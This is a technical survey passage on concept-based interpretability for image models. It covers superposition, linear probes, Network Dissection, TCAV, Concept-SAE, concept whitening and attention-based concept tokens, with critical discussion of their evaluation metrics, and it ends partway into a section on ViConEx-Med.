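# Concept-based interpretability for vision models: named concepts, disentanglement and spatial localisation

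## What counts as a concept inside an image model?

Concept-based interpretability is a field of machine learning that describes the inner workings of image models in words people already use, such as "beard", "wheel" or "striped wing". An image model is a neural network, a stack of layers that each turn one array of numbers into another. The numbers a layer computes for a given image are called its activation, and they are unlabelled. A concept is a property that people can name and recognise in a picture, such as an object, part, colour or texture. Researchers try to match activations to concepts and then test whether the matches are correct.

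Human visual concepts need a working definition because "striped" has fuzzy boundaries and no complete list of them exists. Researchers usually define a concept as whatever annotators have labelled. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) explicitly adopt this definition and use human labels as a scalable proxy for human judgement. However, measurements based on labels will miss any property that a model tracks but nobody has labelled.

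### From pixels to tokens

Many current image models are vision transformers, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). ViT-B/32, the "Base" size with patches 32 pixels wide, cuts an image of 224 x 224 pixels into 49 square patches, in seven rows of seven. Each patch holds 3,072 numbers (32 x 32 pixels with three colour values each), which a learned linear map turns into a vector of 768 numbers called a patch token. The model then puts one more vector in front of the 49, the CLS token (for "classification"), which belongs to no patch and starts out the same for every image. Finally, it adds to each of the 50 vectors another vector that encodes its position.

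The 50 tokens pass through twelve layers. In each layer, a step called self-attention combines information from all the tokens into a weighted mixture for each one, however far apart they are in the picture. A small network then processes each token separately. After the last layer, a classifier uses only the CLS token. Between layers, the model holds 50 x 768 = 38,400 numbers for this image, none of which is labelled "beak".

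The older design, the convolutional network, slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responds at each place. In ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, the grids shrink with depth while the number of filters grows. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) lists 28 x 28 positions with 256 maps near the start and 7 x 7 positions with 2,048 maps at the end. So the last stage of ResNet-50 has the same 49 positions as every layer of ViT-B/32, but information reaches them differently. A convolutional unit's receptive field, the part of the image that can influence it, starts small and widens layer by layer, whereas a patch token in a vision transformer can take in content from the far corner of the image in the first layer.

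### Why single units are hard to name

Recording what each unit responds to identifies a single concept for some units but not others. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied the convolutional network InceptionV1 and found units that respond to curves in one orientation, and another that responds to dog heads from any angle. They also found a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In their visualisations, this unit responds separately to whiskers and eyes, to furry legs and to shiny bonnets, which rules out some subtle quality that cats and cars share. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. Connections between polysemantic units are even harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible relations.

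The leading explanation for why training produces this is superposition, which means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in a small network with five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. The drawback is interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. If features are rare, they are seldom active together, and the network can filter out the faint noise.

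This trade-off improves in high-dimensional spaces, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A vector of 768 numbers therefore has room for far more than 768 features. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of their toy result carries over to real networks.

In a transformer, rotating all the axes of the token space and undoing the rotation in the weights that follow would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no more reason to expect the 412th entry of a token to have a meaning than any other direction. Feature maps and the neurons in the small per-token networks are different, because the model applies a nonlinear function to each of these units separately, which singles out their axes.

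Recent work suggests that size alone does not fix this. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons whose responses recur across independently trained vision models, which ranged from roughly 80 million to 5 billion parameters. These shared neurons respond to fewer unrelated things as models grow, which should make them easier to name. But their number rises only as the total neuron count to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. With fifteen times as many neurons, about the range the study covers, there are four to seven times as many shared ones. Their share of the total therefore falls by more than half, while the other neurons, a growing majority, stay less selective.

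### Concepts as directions

If single units are the wrong place to look, directions are the next candidate: a concept might correspond to a particular weighted combination of units. The linear representation hypothesis turns this into a general claim. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, give it a precise form. An activation a with d dimensions satisfies the hypothesis if

a = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_c d_c

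where the dictionary of directions d₁ to d_c is much larger than the space (c far exceeds d), no two directions overlap by more than a small amount, and only a few of the coefficients z differ from zero for any one activation.

Much of the field assumes this, but there are two separate reasons for caution. One is that the geometry may be wrong. Fel and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. With 32,000 directions and at most eight active per token, theirs recovered over 88% of the variance in the activations. But the directions overlapped more than the hypothesis allows, and the tokens of a single image formed a smooth, connected cloud, which a few independent directions would not produce. The researchers propose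 instead that a concept is a bounded region around typical examples, so that a token counts as "rabbit" if it lies near a rabbit landmark.

The other reason applies even if the geometry is perfect. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that none of the three mathematical conditions requires a dictionary's entries to be meaningful to people. A dictionary can be large, sparse and nearly perpendicular even if no person can interpret its entries.

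### Early ways of finding a concept

The simplest tool is the linear probe, a linear classifier that a researcher trains on frozen activations to test what information they contain. Alain and Bengio, who introduced the name, compare probes to thermometers that take readings at many places without disturbing the system. On ResNet-50, the error of a probe for the image's class fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. The error fell because the class becomes easier to pick out with a linear rule in deeper layers, not because those layers contain more information about the image. They can't, since they receive all their information about it from the earlier layers.

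But a probe can succeed even when the network has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio's probes reduced the error from 8% on raw pixels to 2% using the random layers of a small, untrained digit-recognition network. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews such methodological problems in language research, where probes are most common.

Network Dissection starts with the individual units of a convolutional network and looks for the named concept that each one matches best. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) collected images in which annotators had marked 1,197 concepts, most of them pixel by pixel. For each unit, they kept the top 0.5% of its responses, enlarged the feature map to the size of the image, and compared the resulting patches with the annotators' outlines. They scored each match by intersection over union, which is the area that both cover divided by the area that either covers,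 summed over the dataset. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score passed 0.04. This threshold is low enough that a unit can pass with most of its response outside the concept, and taking only the best match hides any other concepts the unit may match.

In its most useful experiment, a control, "Network Dissection" randomly rotated the axes of one layer. This preserved all the layer's information, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. So in that network, at least, the individual units produced by training matched named concepts better than random mixtures of units did.

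*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), in which the user defines a concept with example images instead of looking for it in individual units. To test for stripes, the user gathers a set of striped images (30 were enough in some of the experiments) and a set of random ones. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary becomes the concept's vector v. The sensitivity ∇h · v, where ∇h is the gradient of the class score with respect to the activation, shows whether the score for "zebra" would rise if the activation moved a tiny step along v. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which the sensitivity is positive.

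Training on any two sets of images yields a vector, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. This guards against noise but does not guarantee that the vector represents the concept it is named after. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because the vector encoded suits.

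### Readable, embodied, used

Probes, Network Dissection and TCAV support different claims, which people who write about interpretability often conflate. A concept may be readable from a layer, one unit may represent it, or the model may use it to reach its answer, but none of these implies another.

Bau and colleagues' rotation shows that a concept can be readable from a layer without having its own unit. A linear probe would do exactly as well on the rotated layer as on the original, even though most of the units that matched named concepts are gone. A good match between a unit and a label is also weaker evidence than it looks, because concepts often appear in the same images. A unit that responds to open water will match the label "duck" rather well. Klotz and colleagues raise this objection in general form and address it by comparing pairs of images that differ in a single attribute.

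A model's internal state can contain readable information that the model doesn't use. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) describes a hypothetical internal state in which one half holds the information and the later layers use only the other half. A probe would find the information, but we would learn nothing from this about the model's behaviour.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that the information a probe can read from a model's activations can differ from the information that affects its answer. They trained a ViT-B/32 to count black shapes on a grid, then used both probes and activation patching, which copies one token's activation at a chosen layer from a run on one image into a run on another to see whether the answer changes. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the shapes' tokens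 with over 90% accuracy, yet copying those tokens didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from these tokens, but copying the token of a single shape from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from one to two. A probe could read the count from the CLS token by the middle layers, but swapping that token changed the answer only near the end of the network.

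This result comes from one model on artificial images, and the architecture explains part of it, since patch tokens can no longer affect the classifier after the last attention step. But *From Perception to Integration* (2026) reports a similar pattern in four models that answer questions about pictures, where some labels stay readable in late layers even though replacing the internal state there no longer shifts the answer consistently.

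TCAV comes closer to showing that a model uses a concept, because it measures how the class score would respond to a small change in activation along the concept's direction. But real images may never change the activation that way. Even when intervening on a component does change the output, the same change can fit several accounts of what the component does, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*.

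### Three approaches and four datasets

Three families of methods now try to do better than naming units after the fact.

- Supervised concept tokens start from a list of concepts and train one internal vector to represent each of them, using labelled images. Some designs add free tokens, unsupervised units that store what the named ones leave out.
- Sparse dictionaries work in the opposite order: a sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions from activations without any concept labels. People or programs then look for names that fit.
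- A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first predicts named concepts and then predicts the class from them. A bird classifier of this type has to commit itself on "hooked bill" before it gets to a species.

Researchers test all three on a few annotated image datasets. CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 312 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour or belly pattern. CelebA has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, labelled with 40 attributes such as eyeglasses and smiling. These labels record whether a property is present but do not outline it. Work on localisation relies on datasets that provide outlines. COCO outlines 80 kinds of everyday object in cluttered scenes, and PartImageNet outlines parts, such as an animal's head or a car's wheels, in about 24,000 photographs.

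CUB's annotators labelled each photograph separately (instance-level labels), but their answers are noisy, so many researchers replace them with the majority answer for the species (class-level labels). Every photograph of a species then has the same attribute labels, even if the bird's belly is hidden. A unit that detects only the species will therefore score as well on belly attributes as one that detects the belly.

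## How can internal tokens be trained to stand for named concepts?

Ordinary training doesn't require a network to represent a concept in one place, so a search for "beard" among its units may find nothing. Supervised training avoids the search by assigning each concept its own token. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for image models that are already trained. It attaches concept tokens to a layer, along with free tokens for information the concepts don't cover.

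They tried the method on ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, and on ViT-B/32. They used each design to predict CelebA's male/female label from a face and to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, into 1,000 categories.

### Labels and masks from other models

Training a token to represent "beard" takes many images labelled for beards, and this method also needs the beard's location in each image. Ding and colleagues get both kinds of label from other models. They prompt GPT-4o to list physical features that apply to several categories and that a program could outline, which allows "fur" but excludes "colour" on its own. The CelebA list has 37 entries. Eleven describe hair, from "blond hair" to "receding hairline", and the rest are features such as "goatee", "button nose" and "adam's apple". The ImageNet list is much longer and includes "spotted fur", "curved beak"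 and "snow background".

A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, then classifies each concept as present or absent in each image. Another program, ClipSeg, uses the image and the concept's name to produce a mask, a map of where the concept appears. If the vision-language model classifies the concept as absent, the researchers set the whole mask to zero. This keeps ClipSeg's errors, such as marking a beard on a clean-shaven chin, out of the beard token's training data.

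The rule also means that errors about whether a concept is present cause errors in the masks. If the vision-language model misses a beard, a correct mask is removed, and if it reports a beard that isn't there, the stray region is kept. Ding and colleagues list label noise as a limitation and warn that it could impose a wrong interpretation on the model under study, though they expect better labelling models to reduce the problem. They report no check against human labels, even though CelebA's annotations cover moustaches and goatees.

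Their other stated limitation comes from the masks. A program can trace the outline of a beard, but not of an abstract property or a texture spread over the whole picture. The GPT-4o prompt filters out many such concepts before training, so the results mostly concern concepts with a fairly clear place in the image.

### From an activation to a score and back

Ding and colleagues first train a concept tokenizer, which turns the layer's activation h into predictions about each concept. A learned projection and a matrix of weights, W_merge, gather evidence from the layer's channels or patches into one vector per concept. This vector is the concept token. Two separate linear maps then read it. One produces the concept score s, which a sigmoid function squeezes into the range from 0 to 1, and the other produces the predicted mask m. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

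L_tokenizer = λ₁‖S − s‖² + λ₂‖M − m‖² + λ₃‖W_merge‖₁

where S and M are the automatic labels for presence and place, and the λs are fixed weights (here 1, 1 and 0.1). The first term penalises wrong scores and the second penalises wrong masks. The third adds up the absolute sizes of the merging weights. This drives most of them towards zero, so that each token draws on only a few channels or patches.

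The penalty here applies to the connections between channels and concepts. It limits how many channels "beard" can draw on, but "goatee" may still draw on the same ones. A standard SAE instead applies a similar-looking penalty to its latents' activity, so that few of them are active for any one image.

The researchers then freeze the tokenizer and train a concept aggregator to rebuild the activation from the tokenizer's outputs. The aggregator multiplies each mask by its score, so a low score blanks out the mask of an absent concept. A small network merges the results, and a final layer with weights W_aggr turns them into ĥ_concept, an estimate of the original activation. The loss for this stage is

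L_aggregator = λ₁‖ĥ_concept − h‖² + λ₂ KL(softmax(W_merge) ‖ softmax(W_aggrᵀ)) + λ₃‖W_aggr‖₁

The first term measures the error between the rebuilt activation and the original. In the middle term, softmax turns a set of weights into shares that add up to one, and the KL divergence measures the mismatch between two such sets. Reducing this mismatch pushes the aggregator to write each concept back into the channels that the tokenizer read it from. The last term keeps the number of these connections small.

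Scores and masks for 37 facial features cannot describe a whole photograph, since they leave out the clothes and the wall behind the person. In the last stage, 36 free tokens fit the remainder. They have their own tokenizer and aggregator, with the same architecture but no labels, and their loss is

L_free = λ₁‖ĥ_free + ĥ_concept − h‖² + λ₂‖t_free‖₁

where t_free stands for the outputs of the free tokenizer and ĥ_free for what its aggregator makes of them. Because ĥ_concept no longer changes at this point, the free part can reduce the error only by supplying what the concept part lacks. The second term is the usual sparsity penalty on activity.

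### What the stages separate

If one objective trained all the parts at once, the reconstruction error would influence the concept scores. The difference between a score of 0.8 and 0.9 might come to encode the lighting because this helped to rebuild the activation. Freezing the tokenizer before training the aggregator prevents this. Training the free tokens last also keeps the aggregator from relying on them for the whole reconstruction and largely ignoring the concept scores.

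Ding and colleagues say that this staging prevents concept information from leaking into the free tokens, but the design doesn't guarantee it. The aggregator receives only the beard's location and the tokenizer's confidence that a beard is present. The beard's colour and texture are part of the remainder, so a free token that stores them will respond to beards.

Training in stages also does not guarantee that a concept score encodes only its concept. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to output scores for "is a four" and "is a five" on a set of handwritten digits that contained neither. They froze it and gave only its two scores to a second network, which had to tell odd digits from even ones. The second network was right 69% of the time, although the true concept labels would have allowed only guessing,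 at 50%. Each score depends on how far an image lies from a boundary, such as the one between "four" and "not four", and this distance also varies with many other features of the image.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, use the opposite order on GPT-2, a small language model. They train an ordinary SAE without labels, then fine-tune it with labels so that each of six relations, such as "birth city", gets its own latent. Without the unsupervised stage, questions activated the right latent 97% of the time, compared with 95% with it, but the reconstruction error was 61% higher. In this setting, the unsupervised stage helped the SAE describe the rest of the activation but made little difference to attaching the names.

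There is little evidence on how interpretable Concept-SAE's free tokens are. Ding and colleagues searched through the tokens by hand and present several whose most activating images share a visible theme. These examples show that some free tokens are interpretable, but not how many.

### Faces against backgrounds

To test whether concept tokens respond to the right part of an image, Ding and colleagues compare two errors. The CelebA concepts describe people's heads, so the concept part on its own should rebuild the activation better on the face than in the background. The localisation ratio divides one error by the other:

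LocR = background error / face error

Each error is the mean squared difference between ĥ_concept and h within its region. For example, hypothetical errors of 0.30 in the background and 0.20 on the face would give a ratio of 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5.

On ResNet-18, Concept-SAE's ratio was 1.47 at layer 5 and 1.40 at layers 7 and 9. The ratio for the baseline, a concept embedding model (CEM), stayed between 0.98 and 1.02. A CEM represents each concept with a pair of learned vectors and trains them only on whether the concept is present. In the example images, the CEM's reconstruction also included irrelevant content such as writing behind the person, while Concept-SAE's stayed within the regions of the chosen concepts.

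Ding and colleagues conclude that their tokens are localised and "cleanly disentangled", but the ratio can't fully support that conclusion. It only compares the face with the background, so a tokenizer that confused the regions for beard and eyes could score just as well. Intersection over union, the measure from Network Dissection, would expose the mistake because it compares each concept's region with that concept's own outline. The tokenizer already predicts a mask for every concept, so this would be easy to calculate, but the researchers don't report it.

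Even a reconstruction that contains no concepts might score above 1. Suppose it ignores the image and always outputs the average activation. Its error in each region then equals the amount by which activations there vary between photographs. CelebA's standard crops put the face in roughly the same position every time, while the backgrounds differ, so the error might well be larger in the background than in the face. Ding and colleagues include no such baseline, so it is hard to say how much of the 1.4 is due to the concepts. The ratio also rises when the background reconstruction gets worse, even if the face reconstruction gets no better.

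Concept-SAE trains on masks and the CEM does not, so the gap between them may come from the extra supervision rather than the design. Testing Concept-SAE without the mask term would settle this. The comparison also omits a standard SAE, although the method's stated purpose is to improve on standard SAEs.

The measurements also cover only shallow layers. Ding and colleagues exclude the deeper layers of ResNet-18 because the features there mix information from across the image and no longer have a clear location. They give no ratio for ViT-B/32, whose patch tokens can mix in distant content from the start.

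### Editing a concept score

The tokenizer is essentially a linear probe with extra parts, so it too can succeed by relying on information the model doesn't use. Ding and colleagues therefore edit the scores to test whether the model's answer changes.

The researchers edited concept scores for CelebA faces that the models had misclassified. Men whom a model had labelled as women often had low scores for "beard", "mustache" and "adam's apple". The researchers raised the scores for "beard" and "adam's apple" to 1.0 for these men, and lowered them to 0.0 for women whom the model had labelled as men. The aggregator combined the edited scores with the original concept tokens to produce a new activation, which replaced the original one, and the rest of the model ran as usual. The edits corrected predictions for both groups. They worked better in the deeper layers of ViT-B/32, but worked well in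 both shallow and deep layers of ResNet-18.

So the aggregator's output for these concepts does affect the answer, which a probe alone couldn't have shown. But "error correction" overstates the result, because the researchers used the true label to choose the direction of each edit, and that label isn't available for a new face. The task also has only two answers, so any strong enough push towards "male" will correct a man whom the model has misclassified. If he is clean-shaven, the edit corrects the answer by encoding a beard he doesn't have.

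Ding and colleagues don't describe two controls that would make the result easier to interpret. Changing an unrelated score, such as "freckles", by the same amount would show whether the effect is specific to beards. Running the model on the rebuilt activation with unedited scores would show how much the replacement alone changes the output. In ViT-B/32, the most effective edits are in deep layers, but they have no localisation results for that model.

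They also use the entropy of the scores, which is high when many scores are inconclusive, to flag adversarial images (photographs with small alterations that mislead a model). In the earliest layers of ViT-B/32 on ImageNet, however, these images lower the entropy instead of raising it. A related test supports using the scores to find where a model is fragile. In ViT-B/32 on CelebA, the alterations shifted the scores most at layer 4 and least at layer 11. Retraining only layer 4 raised accuracy on altered images by 17 percentage points, compared with 4 points for retraining only layer 11.

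### Keeping concepts apart

Concept-SAE's three losses include no penalty on overlap between tokens, such as an orthogonality term, which would push the tokens' directions towards right angles. The labels help separate the tokens. If enough people in the dataset have a moustache without a beard, a token that mixes the two will produce errors, and training will correct it. Labels help much less when concepts usually appear together.

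Many concepts in CelebA often occur in the same photographs. As a result, *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) found that separately trained vectors for "high cheekbones", "smiling" and "mouth slightly open" pointed in very similar directions. The paper proposes adding an orthogonality loss, which pushes the vectors towards right angles. Its weight is adjustable, but if it is too large, the vectors no longer point towards their concepts.

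AlignSAE provides the clearest experiment on how a separation term affects editing. Its loss penalises correlation between the named latents and the free ones. To test the named latents, Yang and colleagues added the direction for a different relation to the activation and checked whether the model's answer changed to match that relation. A successful swap could, for example, make the model answer a question about someone's date of birth with the name of their university. With the full loss, 85% of swaps succeeded. Without the correlation penalty, fewer than 5% did, even though the right latent was still the most active on 69% of questions with unfamiliar wording, where chance would give 17%. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to concept information that had leaked out of the named latents.

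The experiment with GPT-2 answering questions about made-up people shows that a token can indicate its concept fairly reliably and still be almost useless for editing it. The effect may be smaller in image classifiers, which are very different from this setup. Concept-SAE did not fail in this way for beards, since its edits changed predictions, but nobody has tested its other concepts individually.

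Yang and colleagues caution that supervised training produces the neat match between concepts and latents, and that the model itself need not arrange its information that way. This caution applies to all supervised tokens. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) imposes even more structure. It fixes the sparse pattern of concepts in advance, which removes the need for a sparsity penalty, and trains only a decoder. The paper tests the method on the encoded text prompts of Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator.

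### Concept whitening

An older method makes separation a strict rule. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replace one of a convolutional network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel to a mean of zero and a variance of one. Their module also removes the correlations between channels:

ψ(Z) = W(Z − μ), with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

Here Z holds the activations, μ is their mean, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the channels vary together. After whitening, no two channels are correlated, and rotating the axes does not change this. The module can therefore use the rotation Q that gives the example images of each concept the highest average value on the axis reserved for that concept, subject to QᵀQ = I, which keeps the axes at right angles.

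The network trains on its task with ordinary images while Q stays fixed. After every twenty batches, training switches to images of the concepts and updates only Q. The concept images can come from a different dataset. Chen and colleagues cropped objects out of COCO photographs and used them to train Q in networks that recognise 365 kinds of place. Starting from already trained networks, they needed only one more pass through the training data. Accuracy changed little, from 54.7% to 54.9% for ResNet-50 and from 54.5% to 53.9% for ResNet-18.

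Concept whitening changes the network it explains, whereas Concept-SAE leaves the network unchanged and learns to translate one layer's activations into concept tokens. This makes Concept-SAE more useful for understanding a model already in use. But the classifier in a whitened network uses the named axes to make its predictions, while Concept-SAE's tokens affect a prediction only when someone replaces the layer's activation with one rebuilt from the tokens.

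When Chen and colleagues applied whitening to a ResNet-18 with seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between images of different concepts was 0.05, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. It was about 0.74 in a standard network, and also in a network trained without whitening but with a classification loss that tied one unit to each concept. This last network learned to recognise the concepts from labels, but that did not move them apart. Concept-SAE's tokenizer also relies on labels to separate its concepts, so this result is a reason to measure the overlap between its tokens rather than assume it is small.

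Rotating a set of vectors doesn't change the angles between them, so the drop to 0.05 must come mostly from the whitening step, and the drop is weak evidence that each axis matches its name. To check that match, Chen and colleagues tested how well the values on each axis ranked images of its concept above images of the other 79 COCO objects. The axes generally did better than TCAV's concept vectors and the best single filter in a standard network. To test whether the network used an axis, they shuffled its values among the test images. Shuffling "airplane" harmed recognition of airfields much more than recognition of bedrooms.

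An axis can still represent something other than the concept it is named after. At layer 2 of ResNet-18, the images with the highest values on the "airplane" axis mostly showed white or grey objects against a blue background. A layer this early cannot recognise an aeroplane, so the best available rotation aligned the axis with colours that tend to appear with one. Concept tokens on shallow layers may have the same problem, because a beard token can reach a low error by using any feature that reliably occurs with beards.

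Even axes at right angles don't keep concepts pure. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a whitened network to tell whether a handwritten digit was less than 4. They aligned one axis with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", and left the remaining axes free to represent "is a 3". The network met all of Chen and colleagues' purity criteria, but Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict any of the three concepts from any axis, aligned or not.

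The purity tests reduce each axis to a single number per image, but the classifier receives the whole feature map, so it can use information the tests miss. For example, images of a 2 and a 3 can have the same average on the "is a 1" axis but different spatial patterns. Concept-SAE could have the same problem because its aggregator receives a mask along with each score, and a beard's mask can also show the shape of the jaw.

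The other reason is that uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² have zero correlation, even though x determines x². Mahinpei and colleagues therefore recommend minimising the mutual information between axes if the concepts are independent, because mutual information captures every kind of statistical dependence.

In *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) compared several methods, including concept whitening, and concluded that supervision alone may not be enough to produce pure concept representations. But they point out that many of CUB's attribute labels are highly correlated, so a faithful representation should be correlated too. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own requirement that concept axes be uncorrelated, since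 pictures of aeroplanes usually contain sky. They suggest sorting concepts into unrelated topics and letting the axes within each topic correlate.

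## Can attention give each concept a token of its own?

Concept-SAE combines evidence for "beard" using weights that are the same for every image after training. In a vision transformer, these weights apply to patches. Fixed weights suit CelebA, where the chin is nearly always in the same place, but a bird's beak can be anywhere in a photograph. Cross-attention computes new weights for each image, so a concept's token can use whichever patches contain the beak.

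The basic design has one learned vector q per concept, called a query. Learned linear maps turn each patch token into a key k_p, which determines how well the patch matches the query, and a value v_p, which is what the patch contributes. The concept token t is a weighted average of the values:

a_p = exp(q · k_p / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · k_j / √d), and t = Σ_p a_p v_p

where d is the number of entries in the query. The matches q · k_p / √d are called logits, and a softmax turns them into the weights a_p.

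Suppose an image has four patches, in two rows of two, and the query for "beak" has logits 2, 0, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 10.39, so the weights are about 0.71, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. The "beak" token is therefore mostly the first patch's value. Shading each patch by its weight gives a map of where the query attended, though the patch tokens may already contain information from elsewhere in the image.

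The attention weights add up to one whether or not the image contains a beak. Logits of 0, −2, −2 and −2 would produce the same map, even though every patch matches the query less well. The map therefore can't show whether the concept is present, and a model needs a separate score for that.

### Tokens that find their own concepts

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Concepts Tokenization*, used queries of this kind without any concept labels. Their framework, VCT, sets three conditions for concept tokens:

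- Completeness: the tokens together contain enough to rebuild the image.
- Disentanglement: each token reflects one kind of variation, such as the colour of an object, and different tokens reflect independent ones.
- Disorder: the order of the tokens carries no information.

Unlike many transformers with learned queries, VCT does not let its concept tokens attend to one another. Each token depends only on its own query and the image, so it cannot pick up content from the others, and shuffling the queries only reorders the tokens. A second network then mixes the tokens to rebuild the image.

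Blocking this exchange doesn't stop two queries from reading the same information from the same patches, so VCT adds a disentangling loss. During training, the method takes one image's tokens and replaces one of them with the matching token from another image. It decodes the original set and the altered set into two pictures, turns both pictures back into tokens and calculates the difference, ΔC. The loss is

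L_dis = CrossEntropy(norm(ΔC), l)

where norm(ΔC) lists how much each token changed and l marks the token that the method replaced. The loss is small if that token changed much more than the rest. If replacing the token for object colour also alters the one for background colour, the loss rises.

On Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes that vary in six factors, VCT scored 0.88 on DCI, a measure of disentanglement that runs from 0 to 1. The best earlier method scored 0.71. Keeping the concept tokens from attending to one another mattered far more here than the disentangling loss. Removing the loss lowered VCT's score to 0.73, but letting the tokens attend to one another lowered it to 0.008.

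VCT doesn't name its tokens. Its standard version has 20 tokens for the six factors of Shapes3D, and someone has to swap tokens between images and look at the results to learn which one encodes the floor colour. The factors in Shapes3D also vary independently, whereas smiles and high cheekbones tend to appear together in CelebA. Yang and colleagues note that they tested VCT only on small datasets.

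The later *Concept-Centric Transformers* (Hong, Park and Pavlic, 2024) makes the tokens compete for patches. Its tokens are slots, which are concept vectors that the model updates over several rounds of attention. The softmax runs over the slots instead of the patches, so each patch's weights across the slots sum to one. If one slot has a weight of 0.9 for a patch, the others share the remaining 0.1. This discourages several slots from attending strongly to the same patch, which VCT's separate queries can do.

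With concept annotations, the best version classified 91.2% of CUB's test photographs correctly. Without them it still reached 90.9%, but the slots had no names and some mixed several parts of the bird, including one that responded to beaks, eyes and tails. Classification accuracy therefore does not reliably show whether each slot holds a concept people would recognise.

### Supervising the attention map

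If annotators have marked where the concepts are, training can compare the attention weights with their marks. Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues (2022), in *Attention-based Interpretability with Concept Transformers*, introduced a module that does this, the Concept Transformer. It reverses the direction of attention: the patches supply the queries, and each concept has a learned vector that supplies a key and a value. The weights form a matrix A with one row per patch and one column per concept. The column for "beak", laid out on the patch grid, is the beak's map. The loss is

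L = L_class + λ‖A − H‖²

where L_class penalises wrong classes, H holds the weights that the annotations call for, and the last term adds up the squared differences between the two matrices.

The concept vectors are the same for every image, so this module doesn't give a concept a token whose content varies with the image. In the simplest version, the only image-dependent number the classifier receives for "beak" is its average weight over all the patches. This makes the explanation easy to check, because each concept adds its average weight times a fixed amount to each class's score. Rigotti and colleagues prove that setting a concept's average weight to zero always lowers the probability of the class that concept favours most.

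The reversal also makes the concepts compete for each patch's weight, so a patch showing a black, curved beak has to split its weight between "black" and "curved". A patch of empty sky has to give its full weight to concepts it doesn't show.

Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2025) built on this module in *ASCENT-ViT*. They argue that vision transformers handle changes in scale poorly, so they run a small convolutional network beside the transformer. This network produces feature maps at an eighth, a sixteenth and a thirty-second of the image's width, and the method blends them into the patch tokens before those tokens attend to the concepts. On ViT-Base, all the added parts amount to about 2.4% of the model's parameters.

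The training data included concept locations for three of the five datasets. CUB includes the positions of the birds' parts. For AWA2, which has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, the researchers used the segmentation program SAM 2 to outline ten concepts. KITS provides outlines of kidneys, tumours and cysts in medical scans. The other two, Pascal aPY (everyday objects) and Concept-MNIST (handwritten digits), have concept labels but no locations.

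The baselines were a CBM, which uses no maps, and the Concept Transformer module on its own. With ViT-Large on CUB, ASCENT-ViT classified 87.3% of the photographs correctly, compared with 86.3% for the module alone and 81.0% for the CBM. Its maps recovered 87.2% of the annotated concept pixels, compared with 83.6% for the module alone. On AWA2, ASCENT-ViT recovered 73.1% of the pixels and the module 68.0%, but their accuracy was almost the same, at 63.7% and 63.6%. The CBM's accuracy was 53.1%.

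These gains depend on model size. With ViT-Base, the share of recovered pixels rose by only 1.7 points on CUB and 0.1 on AWA2. The measure is also lenient. It counts the annotated pixels that a map covers but does not penalise marking pixels outside them, so a map that marked the entire photograph would score 100%. For KITS, Sinha and colleagues used a stricter measure that also counts background pixels. Accuracy rose from 94.3% to 95.8%, a difference smaller than the reported standard deviations of about two points.

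### Learning the place from presence alone

Outlines are expensive, particularly in medicine, where experts have to draw them. *ViConEx-Med* (Patrício, Teixeira and Neves, 2025) therefore trains only on labels for whether each concept is present in an image. It uses masks only to test the maps, and it needs no diagnoses.

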